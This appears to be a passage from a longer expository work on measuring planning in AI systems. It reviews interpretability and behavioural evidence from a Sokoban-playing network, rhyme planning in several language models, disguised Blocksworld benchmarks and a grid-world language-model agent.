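The most convincing behavioural evidence of planning is success at a task that requires many decisions to fit together. An agent can easily imitate a description of a repair, but a repair has to work to pass tests the agent has never seen. Even then, the model may be remembering a solution it saw in training. Liu and colleagues suspect this of some correct patches, so they repeated their experiments on newer bugs that models are less likely to have seen. Compliance with the plan was 13% lower on average for the newer bugs, though the comparison used only 31 bugs.

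Birch suggests looking beneath the behaviour for what he calls deep computational markers, though he doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The named parts of a scaffold are not deep in this sense. Programmers chose names like "memory" and "planning" because people have those faculties, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that the sentences in such agents are designed to work in line with everyday psychology. The labels are therefore modelled on human psychology too, so a rater who scores an agent from its scaffold code has to check what each part does.

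It is easy to check whether a written plan controls an agent's behaviour. A researcher could replace Eddy's afternoon of composing with a trip to the pharmacy, leave his other memories alone, and see where he goes. If he goes to the pharmacy, the plan controls at least that part of his day. If he composes anyway, the behaviour that seemed to come from the planner comes from his character description or the model's habits. Neither result would show whether the language model also plans within its own network, which has no written plan to edit.

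## A Sokoban player that plans without a planning module

Researchers have run an experiment like the one proposed for Eddy's schedule on a network that has no written plan. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box in a walled grid onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, because the player can't get behind it. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also block the only corridor to another box. A player who always pursues immediate gains will make many levels impossible to finish, so researchers often use Sokoban to test planning.

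### The design

Guez, Mirza and colleagues built the network from standard parts and called the design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, each keeping 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square's numbers, a layer combines them with the numbers for the neighbouring squares, the output of another layer and an encoded picture of the board. The layer also receives a summary of the whole board, so information can travel faster than one square at a time.

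The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Its internal state carries over from one move to the next. A final part turns this state into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

In training, the network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Training made moves more probable when they led to more reward than the network had estimated. This method is model-free, meaning it doesn't require the network to predict what the board will look like after a move. The network also has no component built to make such predictions, and no search program around it like the one around Leela's network.

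### Three behavioural tests

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They then tested for three things they expected of a planner: coping with new situations, learning from limited data, and making good use of extra time.

After a billion training steps on a set of 900,000 levels, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. I2A, an agent with a built-in component for simulating future moves, solved 84% in the same setup. The network had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

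Guez and colleagues trained the network on only 10,000 levels to test learning from limited data. It did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had trained on. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick per move.

In the last test, the trained network had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the network gained only extra computation. Its success rate on a set of harder levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

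The results on new levels rule out a table of stored answers, but good rules of thumb would also work on new levels. Rules of thumb have more trouble explaining why extra time helps, because a rule that goes straight from the board to a move gains nothing from more time. A network might still need several ticks to apply its rules, so the benefit from extra time doesn't settle whether the network plans.

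Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network of the same design and built levels to find out what the extra time was for. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. With a corridor of 2 squares, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. To solve at least half, it needed one extra step with 6 squares, two with 10 and three with 14. We would expect this if some process had to move along the corridor before the network could avoid blocking it.

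The network also sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute before it moves a box. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another copy and noticed that it did this usually near the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. When they made it stand still for six steps first, about three-quarters of these early circles disappeared. When they retrained it with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, it stood still more often, and the total time it spent circling and waiting stayed about the same.

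### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store its plan as a map with arrows on it. They labelled each square with the direction in which a box would next leave it (up, down, left or right), or "never" if no box would leave it again. A similar label gave the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Because the labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, the team recorded the agent's activity as it played 3,000 levels and labelled the squares afterwards.

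They then trained probes to predict these labels. The smallest probes took only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square as input. Such a probe has just 160 adjustable weights, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself.

A probe that always answered "never" would usually be right, because boxes never leave most squares. To avoid rewarding this, Bush and colleagues used a score called F1:

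F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision for "up" is the share of squares the probe labels "up" that are truly "up", and recall is the share of true "up" squares that the probe labels correctly. For boxes, the middle layer had a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.920, which gives an F1 of 0.91. Across the four directions, F1 ranged from 0.91 to 0.93 for boxes and from 0.82 to 0.83 for the agent's own path.

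As a control, the team trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. For boxes, it scored 0 in three directions and 0.31 in the fourth. This control is weak because one square contains very little information about where a box will go. In a fairer comparison, where both probes received a patch of 3 by 3 squares, the control scored 0.40 to 0.42 and the probe on the network's middle layer scored 0.93 to 0.94.

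The method can also give a negative answer. Bush and colleagues tested whether the network stored its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up", by training probes to predict the agent's move a given number of steps ahead. Even when given a whole layer at once, these probes did only slightly better than probes given the board. A rater who had looked only for a list might have concluded that the network had no plan.

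Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar map in their own network. On hard levels, their probe for box directions had an F1 of 0.86, and it could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses the map by editing the map. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short one. The team then altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the first square of the long route had an arrow pointing along it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

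| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe's directions | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe's directions | Box's route: random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set to another. Disturbing the network is therefore sometimes enough to make the agent take the longer route. But the probe's directions worked much more often, especially in the third layer.

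Damaging the network could also make the agent take a worse route, so improving its play is a more convincing test. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels with blocked corridors like those above, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. In some trials, they added an arrow representing the agent stepping into the corridor, as if the plan had already been extended back to the entrance. With suitable settings, changes like this let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed.

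The measured effect depends heavily on how researchers intervene. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change individual moves on hard levels from a standard collection, and redirected a box 49.3% of the time on average. Their interventions tended to fail when the new move would get a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. For the agent's own path, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%, far below the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved on their handmade levels.

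*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that part of the explanation may be that the agent's path matters only when it isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues also fault the earlier probes, which they found had picked up activity that accompanied the plan but didn't control it. When they altered the relevant activations directly, they succeeded 86.3% of the time for boxes and 53.2% for the agent's path.

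### How the plan forms

Those numbers belong to what the 2025 paper calls path channels. A channel is one of a layer's 32 numbers per square, taken across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels. The researchers inspected all of them by hand, classified 59 as path channels, and couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 others. In a "right" path channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right.

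To check this classification, they stopped groups of channels from carrying information over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues used the path channels to trace how the network builds a route from a box to a target. The network first places arrows near the box and the target. Learned connections then extend these arrows on each tick, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Negative values at walls and other obstacles stop routes from running through them.

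Both routes soon appear on the map. On the square where the box stands, the "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other, and whichever is slightly stronger suppresses the other. In the published example, this settled the choice during the second step. In a similar level, both routes stayed active when the researchers cut the connections between the two channels.

The same connections can erase a route. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last few squares, or sometimes the whole route, which lets another take over. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappeared and a longer route formed.

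A plan may also need two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later push in separate long-term channels and moves it to the short-term channels once the earlier push is over.

This account is based mainly on one trained network, although Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main parts in four others. The account also led to the correct prediction that strengthening the connections that extend routes would help on boards much larger than those used in training, where long routes tend to fade. When the researchers multiplied these connections by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board.

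### Which architecture?

A rater who reads this network's design will find no planner, but one who watches it play will see much of what they would expect from a planner, including better results when it has more time. Its learned representations contain routes that form before the agent moves and change when something blocks them. When researchers alter these routes, the agent changes course.

If "architecture" includes what the network learned, the two methods broadly agree. If it means only the design, the inspection has not really produced a verdict. Either way, it would be misleading to report a disagreement between architecture and behaviour. A score based on the design alone would have to be the same for the trained network and for one with random weights, which has learned no routes.

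The term "model-free" can lead to the same mistake. It describes how the network was built and trained, and doesn't rule out a world model learned during training. The connections that extend routes encode which square a box reaches when the agent pushes it in each direction, which is part of a world model. By contrast, the reward-as-cue learner in the two-step task never represented where either door led.

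A network's design affects what it can easily learn. Memory laid out like the board has a matching place to store each arrow, and in Guez and colleagues' comparison, a recurrent network with flat memory solved only 74% of test levels. But Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning even in a ResNet, which keeps no memory between moves, so a rater can't rule out planning just because a network lacks such memory.

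### Search or learned heuristics

A sceptic could accept that the network has a plan but deny that it searches for one. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not search in this sense. They looked for a representation of each plan's value but did not find one. The extra time that a level required was also not clearly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The network might instead draft a route using learned rules of thumb and then keep correcting it.

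Bush and colleagues use a less demanding definition, in which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. Their probes and interventions provide good evidence that the network forms plans and that these guide its actions. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists largely of selected examples in which a bad route disappears and a better one replaces it. In another example, the network failed to switch to a shorter route that opened up when the researchers removed a wall.

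The mechanism found in 2025 makes the sceptical reading harder to defend. The network represents several partial routes at once, obstacles eliminate some of them, and competition selects among the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that activity in the path channels works somewhat like a value, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. They call the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

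But this activity does not record the length of a route, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The agent usually selects shorter routes because they connect the box to the target first. This can count as planning even if nothing evaluates the routes, because breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, also finds the shortest route by reaching the goal first, without scoring each route. A lack of evaluation would be a stronger objection to a claim of goal-directed control, which requires the agent to represent how valuable an outcome is.

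Further interventions could help to separate search from heuristics. Researchers could add a false obstacle signal at the far end of a planned route that is actually clear. The network should switch to another route if it chooses its first push by tracing where the push leads, and set off as before if it chooses the push from nearby features of the board. The 2025 account predicts a switch. A convincing test would cover many ordinary levels and include random changes as a control.

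They could also edit how the network represents the movement of boxes. If they changed the connections for "right" to represent a push as moving a box two squares, a network that plans with those connections should revise every route that includes a push to the right. A network that uses a set of separate rules would change its behaviour only where the edited rule applied, as the lookup table did when someone altered one entry.

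An outcome-devaluation test would help show whether the network weighs outcomes by their value. The trained network's weights don't change during play, so researchers couldn't teach it that one target had become worthless. They could instead weaken its internal signal for that target and leave its map of the walls and boxes unchanged. If the network weighs outcomes, it should then send the box to another target when one is available. Researchers would also have to check that the network still represented the first target as a place where a box could go, because otherwise it might avoid that target only because it no longer detected it.

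## Two language models that rhyme by different means

The Sokoban network keeps its plan on a map of the board, so researchers knew roughly where to look for it. A language model has no board and produces text one token at a time. If it prepares for the end of a sentence, the preparation must be in its activity at earlier words. Rhyme is convenient for studying this because the first line of a couplet sets up a rhyme that the model can complete only at the end of the second.

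Two research teams gave different models the same first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion adjustable weights, continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit".

Either line could come from a model that chose the last word first and wrote towards it, or from one that wrote a sensible line about a carrot and found a rhyme only at the end. Even a line that leads naturally to its rhyme is weak evidence of planning, since a line about hunger and carrots will tend towards "rabbit" anyway. To find out which happened, researchers have to examine and alter the model's internal activity before it writes the last word.

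### Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the language model Haiku. Single neurons in such models tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The team therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Few features are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Researchers name a feature by reading passages in which it is active. For a given prompt, they can then graph which features raise the activity of which others, prune the graph, and group related features by hand.

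Anthropic reports that features in Haiku for the sound of "grab it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. These then promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line. The graph was evidence against the researchers' earlier guess that Haiku wrote its rhymes word by word.

The graph describes the substitute, so the team checked it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". In another test, they suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by promoting features that are active before phrases such as "like a", and suppressing the "rabbit" features removed "like".

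The team then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

This is good evidence that Haiku can write towards a word, but it is less clear how often it does so without help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the substitute may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The injection test can't be used to measure how often Haiku plans by itself, because the researchers put the word at the line break.

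### Criteria for planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted a definition of planning that would apply to any model and any task. Their features come from a sparse autoencoder, another tool that breaks a network's activity into many parts, each rarely active. Suppose a model is about to produce the token *yₙ* and will later produce *yₘ*. A feature *f* at layer *l* and an earlier position *t* counts as planning for *yₘ* if it meets two conditions.

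- **Future-token encoding.** The feature adds a fixed direction, W_l[*f*], to the model's activity. When researchers pass this direction through the matrix that the model uses to score possible tokens, *yₘ* must be among the *K* highest-scoring tokens. The published examples use the top ten.
- **Precursor influence.** Researchers subtract *α*W_l[*f*], for some *α* > 0, from the activity at that position and let the model write on from there. The next token *yₙ* must change, at least one token between *yₙ* and *yₘ* must change, and *yₘ* must disappear from the output.

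Haiku's couplet fits the second condition if *yₙ* is "like" and *yₘ* is "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed "like" to "a", changed the words after it, and removed "rabbit". Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation if a feature encodes the later token but affects the text only immediately before that token appears. They answer "can't say" if the token was already in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

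One of their programming examples shows how the criteria apply. The task is to sort a list of pairs, such as school subjects and marks, by the second item in each pair. Gemma-2-2B has written `return sorted(marks` and is about to add a comma, followed by `key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so the 1 tells it to sort by the second item. A feature on the word "sorted" has "1" as its highest-scoring token, which satisfies the first condition. When the researchers subtract this feature, the model closes the bracket instead of writing a comma. The program therefore lacks the key instruction, including the 1, and fails its test.

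This meets both conditions, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. Closing the bracket removes everything that would have followed, so losing the 1 adds little evidence beyond losing the comma. The feature is also in the model's first layer, where the representation of "sorted" contains little information from the rest of the prompt. It may reflect a learned association between "sorted" and a key of 1, since programmers often sort pairs that way. Researchers could test this by asking for a sort by the third item and checking whether the same feature still promotes "1".

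When Nainani and colleagues applied the two criteria to the carrot couplet, they found no part of Gemma-2-2B's activity that satisfied both at any word before the rhyme. They then inspected by hand the features that contributed to "habit". One group responded to speech sounds and another to words expressing compulsion, such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. Their working hypothesis is that the model combined sound and theme cues at that step.

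The same model did meet the criteria on some programming problems. Of 60 that it solved, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and 36 received neither label. It could also switch between the two from one token to the next. The labels seem to reflect a real difference, because the base version of the model, which was not trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been on planning problems about 1.3% of the time. Problems that call for planning may just be harder, though, and the base version sometimes planned towards a wrong answer.

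### Does planning grow with size?

Haiku and Gemma-2-2B differ in size, training and maker, so we can't tell from this pair why one plans its rhyme and the other doesn't. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. By their definition, a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

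The simplest task requires a model to prepare only one word ahead. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Features for the coming word, such as "accountant", partly caused this choice. Removing them made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

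The boost also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which often got the article wrong on their own. A rater who saw only their output would miss the beginnings of a planning mechanism, much as one who saw only Leela's move would miss its look-ahead.

Couplets gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and when Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But it did not adjust the words leading up to the new rhyme to prepare for it. With the alteration in place, the model was equally likely to supply the new rhyme whether it was finishing the altered line or the original one. The internal activity suggests that this is because the model looked for the rhyme late in the line. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it was well into "Hope flickers where the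 shadows laid" before features for the approaching end of a line became active, and it retrieved the "-ayed" sound from the line above only after that.

Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families in *Where's the Plan?*. Using probes, they could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, more clearly in the largest models. To find out whether the models used this information, they ran each model on a line ending in, say, "fear", and copied its activity into a run where the same line ended in "fright" instead. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the word from the first run.

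| Model | Activity copied at the last word | Activity copied at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The figure for the line break was between 0% and 7% in every model except Gemma-3-27B. The largest model tested was Llama, so size alone doesn't guarantee a high figure. Readable information doesn't guarantee one either, as the probes on Leela already suggested. The last-word column can't separate planners from improvisers, because a model that leaves the rhyme until the end also has to use the word it must rhyme with. The line break has no sound of its own, so if the model uses a rhyme from there, it has carried that rhyme forward. But the test concerns the sound of the rhyme and doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B had already picked a word.

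Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call such planning universal in *What's the plan?*, and find it in all 23 open models they tested, from one billion weights upwards. Their measurements partly agree with Ma and Rui's. They too could redirect the rhyme in every model family by intervening at the last word, and found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Unlike Ma and Rui, they also count interventions at the last word as evidence of planning, provided that the rest of the line adapts.

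To check for this, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete the rest. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model would tend to supply "trick" if the earlier words had been chosen to lead to it. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance. Shared subject matter could explain some of this, because a couplet about darkness is likely to end in "night" even without a plan. But when the researchers steered a model towards a different rhyme, the new lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably. This seems to conflict with the Qwen-3 result. The two teams altered the models in different ways and compared the lines with different baselines, so it is hard to tell which result is more representative.

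### Stacking blocks under false names

Most claims about whether language models can plan are based on whether they solve planning problems. In one such problem, Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time to turn one arrangement into another, and often has to clear other blocks out of the way first. Since descriptions of stacked blocks are common in human writing, researchers also use a disguised version, often called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) says the purpose is to find out whether models rely on common-sense knowledge and how much worse they perform without it.

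Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and replaced every name with a random string. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models could not use outside tools, and a program checked every plan. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row, is a conventional planning program that won a track of a 2023 competition and is unaffected by names.

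| System | All 360, ordinary names | All 360, disguised | Blocksworld (45), ordinary names | Blocksworld (45), disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Claims from a few years ago that language models cannot solve such problems are therefore out of date, and all three developers have since released newer models. The best models still perform somewhat worse without the names, but their performance no longer collapses.

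Failure on disguised problems is weaker evidence of poor planning than it seems. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed progressively more of the terms in small Blocksworld problems. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed, though the shortest solutions stayed the same. The extra failures were plans with badly formed steps or steps that the rules didn't allow at that point. A competent planner that kept misreading the rules would fail in the same way.

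Success is also ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised disguised Blocksworld from its structure, so it could draw on what it had learned about the original. Recognition can't explain all of its success, because it solved only seven fewer problems in disguise across the four domains it never identified. But in its written reasoning for Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a method that always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives. Sokoban has no such method, and the model solved 15 of 45 problems there with ordinary names and 14 in disguise, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu.

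These tests also measure something different from the couplet studies, in which researchers looked for a plan that the model never writes down. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out long reasoning before it answered, sometimes reaching a limit of 65,536 tokens, and wrote much more when the names were disguised. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an open model, QwQ-32B, typically needs 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a disguised problem, and that its internal representations adapt to the strange names as it reasons. A model could therefore do well on the blocks problems by reasoning in writing and still choose its rhymes without planning ahead.

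### What the analyst decides

The negative result for Gemma-2-2B is limited by the autoencoders used, because a plan that matched none of their features would have gone unnoticed. They offered 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000, compared with 30 million for Haiku. They also covered only part of each layer's computation and had learned their features from the base version of the model. Ma and Rui instead copied activity, which requires no list of features, and found almost no effect at the line break in the three smaller Gemma-3 models. This makes it more believable that Gemma-2-2B improvises, although the Gemma-3 models belong to a later generation.

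The result can also depend on how much of the network the researcher alters at once. Ma and Rui looked in Gemma-3-27B for the attention heads (components that move information from one word to another) that carry the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head, or of the top three together, had no measurable effect. Replacing five made the model switch to the new rhyme 46% of the time, an effect that testing the heads one by one would have missed.

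Researchers must also choose how strongly to change the features. Hanna and Ameisen found by manual search that multiplying the old rhyme features by −3 and the new ones by 7 worked well. If the change is too weak, the text stays the same, and if it is too strong, the text becomes incoherent. In one of Nainani and colleagues' programming examples, subtracting a feature produced a column of quotation marks. This removed the later token, as the criteria require, but also removed everything else, and the researchers answered "can't say". The reported planning rate depends on how researchers treat such cases. Gemma-2-2B planned on 54% of the problems that received a label and on 22% of all 60.

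Some steps also rely on human judgement. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped Haiku's features by hand, but they did this before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't fit the names to the results. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. One line they list as a successful injection of "rabbit" ends in "hare". Maar and colleagues object that the evidence rests on a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. A good check would be to have several people label the same features independently, without seeing the interventions, and report how often they agree.

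### Planning a word and planning a project

Haiku's choice of "like a" seems to meet Dung's minimal standard for planning, since the phrase helps the line get to "rabbit". Choosing "an" before "accountant" may qualify too, though it involves only one dependent choice and so is about the smallest possible case. Both belong at the bottom of a scale that runs up to projects with many interdependent decisions.

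A model that does well at the simplest kind of planning isn't necessarily closer to the most demanding kind. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen-3 models used different mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry a rhyme forward contribute little when the model answers questions. If planning a rhyme uses different mechanisms even from planning a one-word answer, it is unlikely to be good evidence of an ability to plan a software repair. Similarly, people prepare some of their words before they say them, but this isn't good evidence of whether they could organise a wedding.

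It would therefore be more useful to report a planning score together with how far ahead the model planned and how many of its choices depended on the goal. In its couplet, Haiku planned one line ahead, and a few words depended on the goal. Models can write plans of hundreds of steps for block problems, but the evidence for planning there comes from the output, and nobody has yet traced how a model arrives at a plan of that length.

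## One grid-world agent judged by behaviour and by internal representations

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues used simple mazes to judge one agent by both its moves and its internal activity. A search program can find the shortest route from any square of a maze, so the agent's moves can be compared with the best ones. Nobody can score a model's word choices in a couplet this way, because there is no single best next word.

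The agent runs on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI that writes some reasoning before it answers. It receives a square grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, along with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It answers with one move (up, down, left or right), receives the updated grid, and chooses again.

Each grid had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side and one of six wall densities, ranging from open rooms to mazes with no loops. The team generated ten grids for each combination, 300 in all, and ran the agent ten times on each. They used the A* search algorithm to find the best moves. If two moves led to equally short routes, either counted as right.

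The agent could always see the whole grid. In early trials with distant squares hidden, it ran into walls and walked towards known dead ends, and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked needlessly. An agent might behave this way because it loses track of where it has been or because it isn't pursuing the goal. Showing the whole grid removes some of that ambiguity.

### Rotated grids and useless keys

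The agent made more mistakes as the grids became harder. It chose a best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. In open rooms every move was right, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% were. We would expect this from an agent that is trying to reach the goal and finds long, winding routes difficult. An agent indifferent to the goal would probably make some mistakes in an open room.

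An agent might also do well through some habit that suits the grids, such as a preference for moving right. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't alter the difficulty of the task, and none made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. The test could have missed a small bias, but a strong one would probably have shown up in 300 pairs of grids.

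The team then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the team removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% took it towards the key. This is limited evidence that the key attracted the agent, because the agent made few wrong moves in this test, and on open ground two of the four possible moves usually bring an agent closer to any given square. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a useless key. The agent picked up that key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

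Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from text about games. The instructions may also have contributed, since in all three tests they explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Repeating the tests without that passage could separate the two explanations.

### A map decoded from the model's activity

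The team next tried to read the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. They recorded activity in an early, a middle and a late layer, at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason, and at three tokens just after it finishes. A probe received this activity and the coordinates of one square, and classified the square as agent, goal, wall, open, or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produces what the team calls a cognitive map, a psychologists' term for an animal's internal picture of its surroundings.

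A non-linear probe with 1,024 hidden units classified about 70% of squares correctly. It identified the goal square correctly 83–99% of the time, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two squares from the true one, even on the largest grids. The probe was worse at recognising walls.

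A different probe predicted the agent's next ten moves from its internal activity. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use its prediction of one move to work out the next. Using activity from after the agent's reasoning, it got the next move right 66.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell quickly over longer sequences, and at best it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases.

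Arghal and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing among four moves, which would get five in a row right about 0.1% of the time. This baseline is very easy to beat. If the route uses only up and right moves, a guesser who knows only that the goal lies in that direction and tosses a coin between the two moves would get five in a row right 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). The decoder may therefore have found little more than the rough direction of the goal. It probably wasn't solving the maze by itself, though, because a larger version with more capacity to do so was not consistently better.

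The accuracy of the map decoded by the probes also fell, from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while the next move became easier to predict. The team suggests that the model represents the whole grid less clearly once it has worked out where to go. A rater who probed the agent only after the reasoning would therefore judge its picture of its surroundings to be poorer than a rater who probed it beforehand would.

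### A wrong move that is right on the decoded map

With a decoded map, the team could test whether the agent's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. For each move, they placed the agent and the goal at their most probable positions on the map, ran the search program on it, and checked whether the agent's move was among the best ones.

A move that is wrong on the true grid can be right on the decoded map. Suppose the agent is in row 5, column 3, and the goal is in row 5, column 6, with rows numbered from the top and no walls nearby. The only best move is right, but the agent goes up, which counts as a mistake. If the decoded map shows the goal one square higher, in row 4, then the goal is three steps right and one step up on that map, so going up is as good as going right.

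Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. This figure is an average over the five grid sizes. The results also varied a great deal with the density of the walls:

| Wall density | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 (open room) | 100.0% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
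| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

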